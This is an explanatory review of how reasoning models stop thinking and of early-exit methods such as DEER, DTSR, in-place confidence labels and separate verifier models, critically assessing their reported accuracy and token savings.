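# Self-evaluation, external stopping criteria and separate judges in AI reasoning

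## How reasoning models stop, and who can judge when they should

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model can decide when to stop, engineers can write a stopping rule, or a separate judge can read the unfinished trace and decide. Stopping too early leaves out work the answer needed, while stopping too late wastes time and money and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. It is hard to say which of these methods most often stops at the right point, partly because published comparisons tend to change several things at once.

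### How a trace closes

The trace is ordinary text. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, examined the output format of open-weight models and found scratch work between special marker tokens, which software uses to keep that text from the user. In many open models, one marker opens the thinking phase and another, the end-of-thinking marker, closes it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead label an "analysis" channel and a "final" channel for the same purpose. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-thinking marker. When the model samples that marker, it stops thinking and begins the answer.

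Whoever runs the model can therefore control the thinking phase by controlling the closing marker. Putting the marker into the prompt skips thinking altogether. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) kept the model thinking by replacing the marker with the word "Wait" each time the model produced it. To enforce a budget, *REChart* (2026), a paper on chart editing, interrupts the model at a set number of tokens, adds an instruction that begins "Time is up", and then adds the marker.

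Some models need such a cap. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) records that, on a fair number of prompts, small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 thinking models never produced the marker and filled their context window with reasoning. This left their benchmark scores near zero until the evaluators imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. Commercial systems combine the model's own decision with such a cap. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. The developer can set an effort level, which is only soft guidance, and a hard maximum on total output.

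### Overthinking

When reasoning models determine their own stopping point, they often continue well past the answer. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a model working on a problem from MATH-500 (500 competition-style mathematics problems) reaches the right answer after 500 tokens and then writes another 452. Researchers call this overthinking. The term covers both wasted text that changes nothing and what *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls harmful overthinking, where the extra text affects whether the answer is correct.

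In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models, with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, and used a language model to mark every candidate answer. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next did not change the answer, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first candidate took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. That gain is small for so many tokens, but a rule that always stops at the first candidate would lose it.

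Harm is trickier to measure because accuracy plotted against length can fall even when no single answer gets worse. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that easy problems finish early, so the traces still running at long budgets belong to harder problems. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoid this by holding the trace fixed. They cut each trace at many points, generate 16 answers from every cut, and find the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Across six models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that peak, and accuracy after full thinking was 9.03 percentage points lower than at the peak.

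Part of the nine-point drop comes from luck in choosing the peak. With 16 answers per cut, estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points when the model is right half the time, and the peak is the highest of many such estimates. In these data, a larger share of tokens after the peak also did not mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the peak and accuracy fell by only 1.83 points; on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 61.4% and 16.98 points. More important for the choice of judge, two traces from the same model on the same question differed by about 20 points, on average, in the share of tokens after the peak. A rule based only on the question cannot detect that difference, so whatever decides when to stop has to read the trace.

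One explanation for why models keep reasoning after they reach an answer is reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, studied GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several traces per problem and gives every token of a trace the same credit. If a trace reaches the correct answer in ten sentences and double-checks it for thirty more, all forty sentences get the same credit. When they trained a small Qwen3 model this way, words about checking became more frequent before and after the first correct answer, and successful traces repeated their answers more often than failed traces on the same problem. Their gradient argument is a simplified approximation that shows how the habit could spread, but not that training makes every late token more likely.

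The habit may also come with a benefit. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. Training on the longest traces raised accuracy by 4.05 points over training on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The extra checking in the training data taught the models to solve problems, and they learned to do the extra checking too.

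Researchers disagree about whether a model can tell that it is done. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of the redundancy in reasoning to models failing to recognise that they have reached a correct answer. Huang and colleagues think models do recognise this but ordinary sampling hides it. They ran a search that continues several partial traces at once, favouring those with the highest average probability over their whole length. In the surviving traces, the end-of-thinking marker ranked first among the candidate tokens when it appeared. On 100 MATH-500 problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its thinking from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. However, searching over several traces also finds better traces, so the gain does not come purely from knowing when to stop.

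### The four parts of an early exit

Early exit means closing the reasoning trace before the model would have closed it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the many published methods into four parts: when to check, what evidence to use, the rule that turns the evidence into a decision, and the intervention that closes the trace. The paper also prints a short trace in which gpt-oss-20b looks for the inverse of 997 modulo 1000, the whole number *x* for which 997*x* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 1000.

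The model replaces 997 with −3, its equivalent modulo 1000, so 3*x* must equal 999 modulo 1000. After a "Wait" and some back-and-forth about whether it can divide by 3, it gets *x* = 333. It then writes "But let's double-check" and multiplies 997 by 333, with another "Wait" halfway through, to get 332,001, which leaves the required remainder of 1. It states the answer, raises "other nuance", states the answer again, and derives 333 a second time with Euclid's algorithm.

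Checking after every token would take far too much compute, so methods check only at selected points. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is Thinking Enough?* that the earliest point at which a model could already answer correctly was often followed by words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "But let me check". In the example, the first "Wait" comes before 333 appears, and "But let's double-check" comes just after. Other methods check at fixed intervals. Min and colleagues use a small model that flags a step that mostly repeats the previous one.

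To decide when to stop a model's reasoning, software commonly uses a trial answer as evidence. It copies the unfinished trace, adds a cue for the final answer, and lets the model complete it. Suppose the trace has reached "But let's double-check" and the model writes 333 as three digits with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97. The geometric mean of these probabilities, about 0.983, is a measure of the model's confidence in that answer.

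Min and colleagues stop the reasoning when a trial answer has a confidence above 0.98 and the next checkpoint gives the same answer with a confidence no more than 0.03 lower. If the checkpoint at the "Wait" inside the multiplication again gives 333, with a confidence of, say, 0.97, reasoning ends there.

To close the trace, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker, and the model then writes its answer. In this case, the model skips the rest of the multiplication, the restatements and all of Euclid's algorithm. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model stopped at an unusual point may continue its derivation in the space meant for the answer.

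### Who could make the call

At "But let's double-check", at least six different judges could decide whether 333 is good enough.

| Judge | What happens at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The model's own closing | The model samples its next token; thinking ends only if that token is the end-of-thinking marker |
| In-place self-judgement | A question inserted into the trace asks the model to rate its reasoning so far, and the model answers in the same context |
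| Separate-context self-judgement | A new prompt shows the same model the problem and the trace, as an object to assess, and asks for a score |
| Another model | A different model receives the problem and the trace and gives the score |
| A program | Code multiplies 997 by 333 and checks that the remainder is 1 |
| A designed threshold | Code compares a number, such as the 0.983 above, with a cutoff |

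In the actual trace, the first judge made the decision, and thinking continued. The program looks unbeatable here only because an inverse is easy to verify by multiplication, and most questions have no such check. The program that Wei and colleagues used in training extracts a candidate answer after each sentence and verifies it, but a user with a new question usually has nothing to verify an answer against. Another model can judge when to stop without such a check. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, FlashThink, that uses a separate verification model to decide after each chunk of reasoning whether to stop.

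The designed threshold is the judge most likely to cause confusion, because people call it external. Xiang and colleagues, for example, contrast a model's self-evaluation with "externally designed criteria". People do choose the formula and the cutoff, but in the formulas that Tan and colleagues collect, the evidence comes from the model itself. These formulas use the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a trial answer to calculate either an average confidence or an entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation.

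Even when a model rates its own reasoning from 0 to 100, engineers have written the prompt, chosen the words that trigger it and set the score at which reasoning stops. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the distinction between self-evaluation and external criteria by classifying methods according to the evidence they use: hidden states (the model's internal activations), complete trial answers, or lighter signals that need no complete answer. Their scheme puts DEER, which sets a threshold on the confidence of a trial answer, in the same class as DTSR, which asks the model whether its reasoning suffices, though Xiang and colleagues present the two as opposites.

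"Does self-judgement beat external criteria?" is therefore too loose a question to test. It helps to ask three narrower ones.

1. Does the model's own judgement beat a designed criterion? A fair test uses the same model, traces and checkpoints, and changes only whether the decision comes from the model's assessment or from a formula over its outputs.
2. Does the same model judge better outside the context in which it wrote the reasoning? Here the model and the question put to it stay fixed, and only the framing changes: a rating inside the trace, or a rating of the trace in a new prompt.
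3. Does a different model judge better than the one that wrote the trace? Both should receive an identical prompt.

If a separate-context rating beats a confidence threshold, the improvement might come from asking the model at all, from the new prompt, or from asking about all of the reasoning instead of only the trial answer. Xiang and colleagues ran extra variants of both DEER and DTSR to separate the effects of the first two. Similarly, a large model that checks a small one better than the small one checks itself may just know more mathematics.

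### What reliable means

The basic measure of a stopping rule is how much accuracy it loses for a given saving of tokens. In tests by Min and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a rule that stops when successive trial answers agree saved 81.9% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 58.0% to 35.1%. Their own rule saved 35.6%, with accuracy at 60.2%. Any tokens the judge uses have to be subtracted from the saving, and for some rules they exceed it. Guan and colleagues also calculate the best accuracy that any choice of stopping points could have reached, in hindsight, at each token budget. No deployable rule can match it, but it shows how much room is left for improvement.

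A judge that produces a score can also be tested apart from any stopping rule. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing would give 0.5, and 1 is perfect. Scores are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that about 80% of the items scored at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy across bins of items with similar scores. The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct item and 0 for an incorrect one, so lower is better.

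A judge can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If it scores every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.97, its AUROC is 1, but a rule that stops when the score passes 0.95 will stop on every answer, including the wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right and the judge scores every answer 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

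*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* argues that a judge can't determine when to stop just by predicting whether a trace will eventually end in a correct answer, because stopping helps only if the current answer is more likely to be correct than the eventual one. Tan and colleagues computed AUROC, expected calibration error and Brier scores for methods that decide, before any reasoning, whether a model should think at all, and found that these measures did not fully explain which methods worked. A high AUROC is a reason to try a judge in a stopping rule, but accuracy and token counts are needed to determine whether it helps.

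## The experiment that set self-evaluation against confidence thresholds

Xiang and colleagues presented the most direct comparison of a model's own judgement with a designed threshold at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They compared their own rule, DTSR (Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning), with the confidence threshold of DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning). They concluded that self-evaluation is a more reliable guide to stopping than externally designed criteria, and that it works properly only when the model evaluates its reasoning from a third-person perspective. The evidence that self-evaluation is more reliable is fairly good, but only for one family of models. The claim about the third-person perspective rests on a single comparison on one benchmark.

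### How DEER and DTSR decide

DEER is the older method, which Yang, Si and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025). The software draws a trial answer each time the model writes "Wait". For each token of that answer, DEER takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token, and then averages over the *n* tokens:

*C* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ) / *n*, where *m*ₜ is the highest probability at token *t*.

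If *C* is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the software closes the trace. Otherwise it discards the trial answer, and the model continues from where it left off.

An average can be high even when the model is unsure of one token. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 1 and the tenth has 0.55. The mean is 0.955, which is high enough to stop the reasoning. The code repository, *DEER* (2025), reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident and provides a modified version for them. This version uses the geometric mean, which is 0.942 in this example and too low to stop the reasoning. It also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker right after the trial answer. So on the models that Xiang and colleagues tested, DEER already combined a calculated confidence score with a decision by the model.

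DTSR checks the trace at "Wait", "Alternatively" and phrases such as "But let me" if the model has written at least 64 tokens since the last check. It then builds a new prompt with the question under one heading and the trace under another. The same model is asked to rate from 0 to 100 its confidence that the trace is sufficient to solve the question. A score of 100 means the answer follows without further reasoning. The prompt also contains an empty thinking section, so the model has to give the number immediately.

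Xiang and colleagues set the threshold at 100. Their printed algorithm requires a score above the threshold, which is impossible, but in their worked examples the model exits at exactly 100. In one programming problem, the scores at successive checks were 50, 90 and 100. The whole response took 824 tokens, compared with 10,596 without early exit.

DEER represents the external criteria in this comparison, but Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to use the model's implicit awareness that it has reasoned enough. DTSR needs no trial answer, so it can also handle code and open-ended questions, where a trial answer would be long.

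### The main comparison

Xiang and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500, AMC 2023 (40 competition problems), GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench. The averages were as follows.

| Model | No early exit | DEER | DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9%, 6,510 tokens | 79.3%, 4,532 tokens | 81.0%, 4,428 tokens |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4%, 5,761 tokens | 83.0%, 4,367 tokens | 84.8%, 3,748 tokens |
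| Qwen3-32B | 84.7%, 5,638 tokens | 83.1%, 4,318 tokens | 84.6%, 4,010 tokens |

DTSR saved between 29% and 35% of the tokens and stayed within a point of full reasoning's accuracy. DEER saved slightly fewer tokens and lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points. Skipping the thinking phase reduced Qwen3-14B's token count to 1,302 and its accuracy to 73.6%.

The gaps are small, and the averages make some of them look more reliable than they are. The averages weight every benchmark equally, even though a single AMC problem changes that benchmark's score by 2.5 points. On Qwen3-14B, most of DTSR's 1.8-point lead over DEER comes from GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench. The 3.6-point gap on GPQA-Diamond is seven questions out of 198, and a single run on that benchmark has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

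The result is more convincing because it repeats so often. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, DTSR was more accurate than DEER in 13 and tied in the other two. It also used fewer tokens in 13 of the 15. The three models are related and answered the same questions, so these are far from 15 independent trials, but luck alone would be unlikely to produce such one-sided results.

It is less clear that the judge explains the difference, because the two rules also had different opportunities to stop. DEER checks only at "Wait", while DTSR checks at a longer list of words and skips those that come too close together. When Yang and colleagues moved DEER's checkpoint from "Wait" to "Alternatively" on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, with 473 extra tokens. This change left the judge the same, yet it made a bigger difference than replacing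 DEER with DTSR did on any of the Qwen3 models.

A further problem is that Xiang and colleagues tested only the Qwen3 family, whereas the conference version of the DEER paper (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that DEER raised average accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0% on 11 models. DEER's developers had already found that its confidence estimates were too high for Qwen3. This puts DEER at a disadvantage, so a self-evaluation rule that beats it there may not beat it on models whose probabilities track correctness better.

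### Confidence alone against the closing marker

On Qwen3 models, DEER has two conditions for stopping, so Xiang and colleagues tested each one separately. DEER-1 stops whenever confidence in the trial answer is high enough. DEER-2 ignores confidence and stops whenever the model follows its trial answer with the end-of-thinking marker. On MATH-500, DEER-1 was less accurate than both DEER-2 and the full version of DEER.

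In their interpretation, models learn during training to close the trace after an answer they judge correct, so the marker amounts to a self-assessment. The result supports something like this. If the model emitted the marker after every stated answer, DEER-2 would stop at the first checkpoint and its accuracy would fall sharply. Since DEER-2 outperformed DEER-1, the model must not have emitted the marker in at least some cases where high confidence would have ended the reasoning too soon.

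However, a stricter rule would probably also be more accurate whatever information it used, because rules that stop later usually lose less accuracy. A cutoff of 0.95 is lenient for a model that assigns high probabilities to nearly everything. As with the judge that scores right answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.97, an overconfident signal may still rank answers well and only need a higher cutoff. A fair comparison would raise DEER-1's threshold until it used as many tokens as DEER-2, then compare their accuracy. Xiang and colleagues base their argument on accuracy at one setting. This shows that the threshold failed on Qwen3, but not that the model's own signal contains better information.

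DEER-2 is also a somewhat odd example to base the argument on, because it uses in-place judgement, which did poorly in the paper's other small experiment.

### The same question inside and outside the trace

To test whether the new prompt matters, Xiang and colleagues built a variant, DTSR-1, that inserts the same request for a score directly into the unfinished trace. The table below compares the two versions' MATH-500 results for Qwen3-14B and gives the number of correct answers that each percentage represents.

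| Rule | Accuracy | Correct out of 500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 95.4% | 477 | 4,503 |
| DEER | 94.4% | 472 | 2,601 |
| DTSR (new prompt, threshold 100) | 95.0% | 475 | 2,247 |
| DTSR-1 (in the trace, threshold 100) | 94.2% | 471 | 3,254 |
| DTSR-1 (in the trace, threshold 95) | 93.8% | 469 | 2,457 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the model cannot accurately assess its reasoning while still producing it. The accuracy difference behind this conclusion is 0.8 points, or four problems, at equal thresholds.

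A gap of four problems out of 500 could easily be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 95% on 500 problems, that is √(0.95 × 0.05/500), or about 1 percentage point. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 0.8-point gap is roughly half a standard error.

Since both variants answered the same problems, a paired test is more sensitive, but the difference is still not statistically significant. The test counts only the problems that one variant got right and the other got wrong. In the most favourable case, there were exactly four such problems, and DTSR got all four right. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. If there were 20 such problems and DTSR won 12 to 8, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

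Xiang and colleagues say they ran each dataset three times and averaged the results, which would reduce the noise. Yet every MATH-500 accuracy in their tables is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, the value of one problem in a single run of 500, and every AMC accuracy is a multiple of 2.5. Averages of three runs would usually fall between these multiples. The figures appear to come from single runs, so it makes sense to apply the single-run error.

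The token difference is much less likely to be due to chance. With the threshold at 100, the in-place version, DTSR-1, wrote 1,007 more tokens per problem than DTSR, or 45% more. The paper gives no spread for these counts, but if lengths varied between problems with a plausible standard deviation of 3,000 tokens, the difference between two runs of 500 problems would have a standard error of about 190 tokens. The gap would be more than five times that. DTSR halved the length of the reasoning, while DTSR-1 cut it by 28%.

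However, most of this gap disappears when the in-place threshold drops from 100 to 95. DTSR-1 then uses 2,457 tokens, 210 more than DTSR, a difference of about one standard error on the same assumption. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how the model uses the scale. It seems to have been less likely to give full marks inside the trace, which doesn't necessarily mean it was worse at telling good work from bad.

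DTSR remains ahead on both measures at either threshold, so the data lean towards the separate prompt. But the same results would also appear if the two prompts ranked traces almost equally well and only one had a well-chosen cutoff. Xiang and colleagues chose 100 after trying several thresholds for DTSR on MATH-500, the benchmark on which they then compared it with DTSR-1. They tried only two thresholds for the in-place prompt. Plotting accuracy against tokens for both prompts across the whole range of thresholds would show whether one curve lies above the other.

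The prompts in DTSR and DTSR-1 differ in more than perspective. DTSR puts the request in a user's message, the form in which chat models learn to receive instructions, while DTSR-1 puts it in the middle of the model's own thinking, with no sign that anyone else wrote it. DTSR also closes the thinking section before asking for the number, while DTSR-1 leaves it open, under a system prompt that tells the model to reason step by step. The request refers to "the provided thought", which makes sense below a heading that says "Thought" but less sense inside the thought itself. Any of these differences could lower the quality of the score without the model being worse at judging its reasoning from within. The comparison also covers only one wording, one model and one benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues later tested DTSR on recorded reasoning, but they used the in-place form to keep cached computation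 usable, so their results don't test the separate prompt.

### Whether the two conclusions conflict

Xiang and colleagues seem to claim both that a model's own judgement is the best guide and that the model can't judge its own reasoning. These claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. DEER-1 and DEER-2 differ in whether they use answer probabilities or the closing marker as evidence, but they take it from the same context. DTSR and DTSR-1 use the same question in different contexts. A model could have useful information about whether it is done that shows partly in the marker and more clearly in a score it gives in response to a new prompt.

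A model may also be good at one kind of in-place judgement and bad at another. During training, it closes a trace many thousands of times, and its rewards depend on the answer that follows. It presumably gets little practice at interrupting itself to write a number between 0 and 100. This difference in training would explain why the marker does well in DEER-2 and the number does badly in DTSR-1, without assuming that models are generally bad at judging their own reasoning. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

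The table casts doubt on the stronger claim that any form of self-evaluation beats a designed criterion. At a threshold of 100, DTSR-1 solved one fewer problem than DEER and used 653 more tokens. At 95, it used 144 fewer tokens than DEER but solved three fewer problems. Asking the model for a score inside its trace therefore brought no visible benefit over DEER on this benchmark. Self-evaluation led only with the new prompt, and that lead was also small, at three problems and 354 tokens.

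### In-place judgement that worked

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, got better results by having the model judge its own reasoning as it thinks. Their system prompt tells the model to assess its confidence along the way and consider whether it has explored the problem enough and looked for errors. The model chooses from ten labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain" (a probability between 0.9 and 1). At each "Wait", the software inserts the opening of a confidence tag and the model fills in the label. Reasoning ends when the model chooses "Almost certain". If it tries to finish with a lower label, the software replaces the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" and the model continues.

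The experiment tested three 32-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, AMC 2023, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of 30 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The results are averages over three runs.

| Model | No early exit | DEER | In-place confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.75%, 9,260 tokens | 77.48%, 7,529 tokens | 79.17%, 7,512 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.32%, 8,148 tokens | 78.78%, 5,630 tokens | 81.25%, 6,624 tokens |
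| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.75%, 7,057 tokens | 68.24%, 5,778 tokens | 67.37%, 5,387 tokens |

In-place confidence saved 19–24% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy on any model. Its results against DEER varied by model. On QwQ, it was more accurate at about the same length. On Qwen3, it was 2.5 points more accurate but used 994 more tokens. On the distilled DeepSeek model, DEER was more accurate but used slightly more tokens. DEER was less accurate than full reasoning only on Qwen3, which again suggests that answer probabilities work unusually badly for that model family.

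The accuracy differences here are fragile too. On Qwen3, the AIME sets account for 72% of the gap between in-place confidence and DEER, yet on those sets the two methods differ by only eight correct answers out of 180 attempts (three runs on 60 problems).

Xiang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B, and the two papers share some benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of separate and in-place judgement. On MATH-500, DTSR cut 41% of the tokens and in-place confidence cut 33%. On GPQA-Diamond, DTSR cut 18% and in-place confidence cut 30%. Accuracy rose slightly in all four cases relative to each paper's own baseline. The set-ups differ too much to show which method is better, but the figures are hard to reconcile with Xiang and colleagues' claim that only a third-person view lets the model judge well.

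Kim and colleagues probably succeeded where DTSR-1 struggled partly because their model is told in advance what the request means. Labels may also be easier to use than numbers. Or the gain may have little to do with stopping. A prompt that tells the model to look for gaps and errors could improve the reasoning, and in the paper's illustration the confidence labels stay in the trace, where the model can read them later. Kim and colleagues didn't run the same prompt with the stopping switched off, so their results can't show whether the gain came from better reasoning or better-timed stopping.

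QwQ had the same trouble with the scale as Qwen3 did under DTSR. Most of its ratings were in the top few classes, so nearly all the useful information lay in whether it picked the highest one. On one AIME set, lowering the threshold from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" reduced accuracy from 76.67% to 70%, while lowering it one more step made little difference. The ratings agreed only loosely with token probabilities (a correlation of 0.33). Asking a model how confident it is and reading its probabilities evidently measure somewhat different things, so one could work where the other fails.

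### A separate model as the judge

*FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan et al., 2025) used a separate verifier to decide whether to stop after each chunk of reasoning. The verifier was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model without a long thinking phase.

With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoning model, the average score over four benchmarks was 87.00 without early exit and 87.15 with FlashThink, which removed 77% of the reasoning tokens. For QwQ-32B, the score rose from 83.56 to 83.87 with a similar reduction in tokens. The score of a distilled 70-billion-parameter model fell by about a point. These reductions are far larger than those of DTSR, but they don't count the tokens that the verifier reads and writes, and the models and benchmarks are different.

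The verifier is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so superior mathematical knowledge can't be the reason it works. It may not need much knowledge, because it doesn't have to certify an answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 must solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ, and the verifier stops the reasoning when the model has written only that both sides could have the same base. The model then works out that 8 = 2*x* in its answer and finishes in 137 tokens, compared with 1,850 for its full reasoning. The reasoning is "enough" when the model can complete the solution from that point, so some of the work moves from the trace into the answer.

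Changing the verifier had an effect similar to moving a threshold. On GSM8K, larger Qwen2.5 verifiers reduced accuracy less but also saved fewer tokens, and the trend on GPQA-Diamond was similar. A verifier that stopped the model less readily would produce the same pattern even if it were no better at telling finished reasoning from unfinished.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the verifier on partial traces, marking each as sufficient if the answer generated from it was correct or scored the same as the original. The largest improvement was on GPQA-Diamond with QwQ-32B, where accuracy rose from 58.08% to 62.73% and the saving from 65% to 76%. This result deserves little weight because the training data came from GPQA Main and GPQA Extended, which both contain the Diamond questions. The 994 training items match the combined size of the two sets, so apparently nobody removed the test questions.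 On GSM8K, which has a separate training set, fine-tuning increased the savings by about three points for both models, while accuracy rose by 2.1 points with QwQ-32B and fell by 0.4 with DeepSeek-R1.

FlashThink shows that a judge that did not write the reasoning can stop it early with little loss of accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did not ask DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B to judge the same chunks, either within the original context or in a new prompt, so it remains open whether the small verifier chose better stopping points than the reasoning models would have.

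## Stopping rules compared on recorded reasoning

When Xiang and colleagues compared DTSR with DEER, the model wrote new reasoning for each rule. Two runs on the same problem can take different routes, so part of any gap may come from the reasoning and not from the rule. Researchers can remove this noise with a replay, in which they record one full trace per problem and apply every rule to the same text. Two large replay studies appeared in the autumn of 2026. In both, DEER's threshold on the confidence of a trial answer performed better than most of the other rules, including, in one study, a rating that the model gives inside its own trace. Neither study tested a rating requested in a separate prompt.

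### How a replay works

In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the model first solves each problem without interruption, and the software stores the whole trace. The software then steps through the stored text as if the model were still writing it. At each checkpoint, such as a "Wait", the model writes a short trial continuation from that prefix, which is shared by all the rules applied there. No rule uses anything later in the trace. When a rule's stopping condition is met, the model writes a final answer from the prefix for grading, while the software continues testing the other rules on the rest of the trace. If a rule's condition is never met, the answer from the full trace is used for that rule.

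Replaying recorded reasoning gives the same stopping decisions as a live run only if the rule doesn't change the reasoning. The in-place method of Kim and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its instructions and confidence labels become part of what the model reads. A replay also doesn't give every rule the same checkpoints, so one rule can still outperform another because it had better stopping points to choose from.

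### Ten rules and a hindsight oracle

Nguyen and colleagues ran ten stopping rules on five open models: Gemma 4 E4B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5 in two sizes, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Five of their eight benchmarks cover mathematics and science. LiveCodeBench covers programming, and TruthfulQA and HaluEval test for factual errors.

For comparison, they built an oracle that uses the known answers to pick, for each question, the smallest of several fixed reasoning budgets at which the model answered correctly. In mathematics and science, this raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% with full reasoning to 89.4%. Some of the gain is luck, because the oracle counts a question as solved if any of several sampled answers is right. HaluEval questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random at each of five budgets would be right at least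 once 97% of the time. The gap to the oracle therefore overstates how much a better judge could gain, especially on factual questions like these.

Their efficiency measure, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency or TITE, compares a rule with the oracle on accuracy and cost together:

TITE = *G* × *E*, where *G* ≈ (*a* − *a*₀) / (*a*ₕ − *a*₀) and *E* = *C*ₕ / *C*.

Here *a* is the rule's accuracy, *a*₀ is the accuracy without any thinking, and *a*ₕ is the oracle's accuracy. *C* and *C*ₕ are the numbers of tokens that the rule and the oracle generate, including trial answers. Both fractions stay between 0 and 1. For gpt-oss-20b in mathematics and science, *a*₀ is 0.381, *a*ₕ is 0.894 and DEER's accuracy is 0.773, so *G* is about 0.76. DEER's TITE is 0.381, which implies that DEER used roughly twice as many tokens as the oracle.

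TITE gives computation as much weight as accuracy, so a rule that uses little computation can score higher despite giving more wrong answers. On the same benchmarks, the Statistical Early Exit rule kept gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy of 82.4% and got a TITE of 0.191. DTSR-1, the in-place version of DTSR, lost 12 points of accuracy and got 0.281. Anyone who can't accept losing correct answers would rank Statistical Early Exit higher, so the table below gives accuracy.

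| Model | Mathematics and science: full / DEER / DTSR-1 | Code: full / DEER / DTSR-1 | Factuality: full / DEER / DTSR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0 / 57.3 / 58.6 | 41.5 / 41.3 / 40.6 | 55.9 / 55.9 / 56.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 / 77.3 / 70.4 | 51.0 / 52.8 / 46.4 | 61.1 / 59.4 / 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2 / 68.6 / 52.9 | 42.4 / 37.0 / 29.0 | 56.9 / 46.5 / 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1 / 74.0 / 53.9 | 53.0 / 44.5 / 34.2 | 63.5 / 58.1 / 54.7 |
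| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9 / 71.5 / 51.7 | 38.2 / 36.5 / 24.7 | 54.0 / 56.5 / 54.1 |

In mathematics and science, DTSR-1 was 7 to 20 points less accurate than DEER on four of the five models and 1.3 points more accurate on the fifth, Gemma. On Qwen3.5-9B, DTSR-1 scored 53.9%, barely above the 51.3% that the model scores without thinking. In code, DEER was more accurate on every model, though by less than a point on Gemma.

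On factuality, DTSR-1 led on three models by at most 2.5 points and trailed on the other two. The two rules did worse than no thinking on both Qwen3.5 models, so neither would be worth using there.

The in-place rating, DTSR-1, stopped late in Xiang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 and lost only 1.2 points of accuracy compared with full reasoning. Here, Nguyen and colleagues instead count it among the aggressive rules, which save more tokens but often lose a lot of accuracy. How readily a model gives itself full marks seems to vary a great deal between models and set-ups. A model that writes "100" too soon is hard to correct for, because DTSR's default threshold of 100 is already the top of the scale. DEER's threshold, by contrast, can be raised from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.9999.

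These results don't count against DTSR in its original form, because the audit put the request inside the trace and DTSR uses a new prompt. Continuing the trace takes little extra compute, since software can store the model's computation on what it has already read (the KV cache), but DTSR's new prompt makes the model read the whole trace again.

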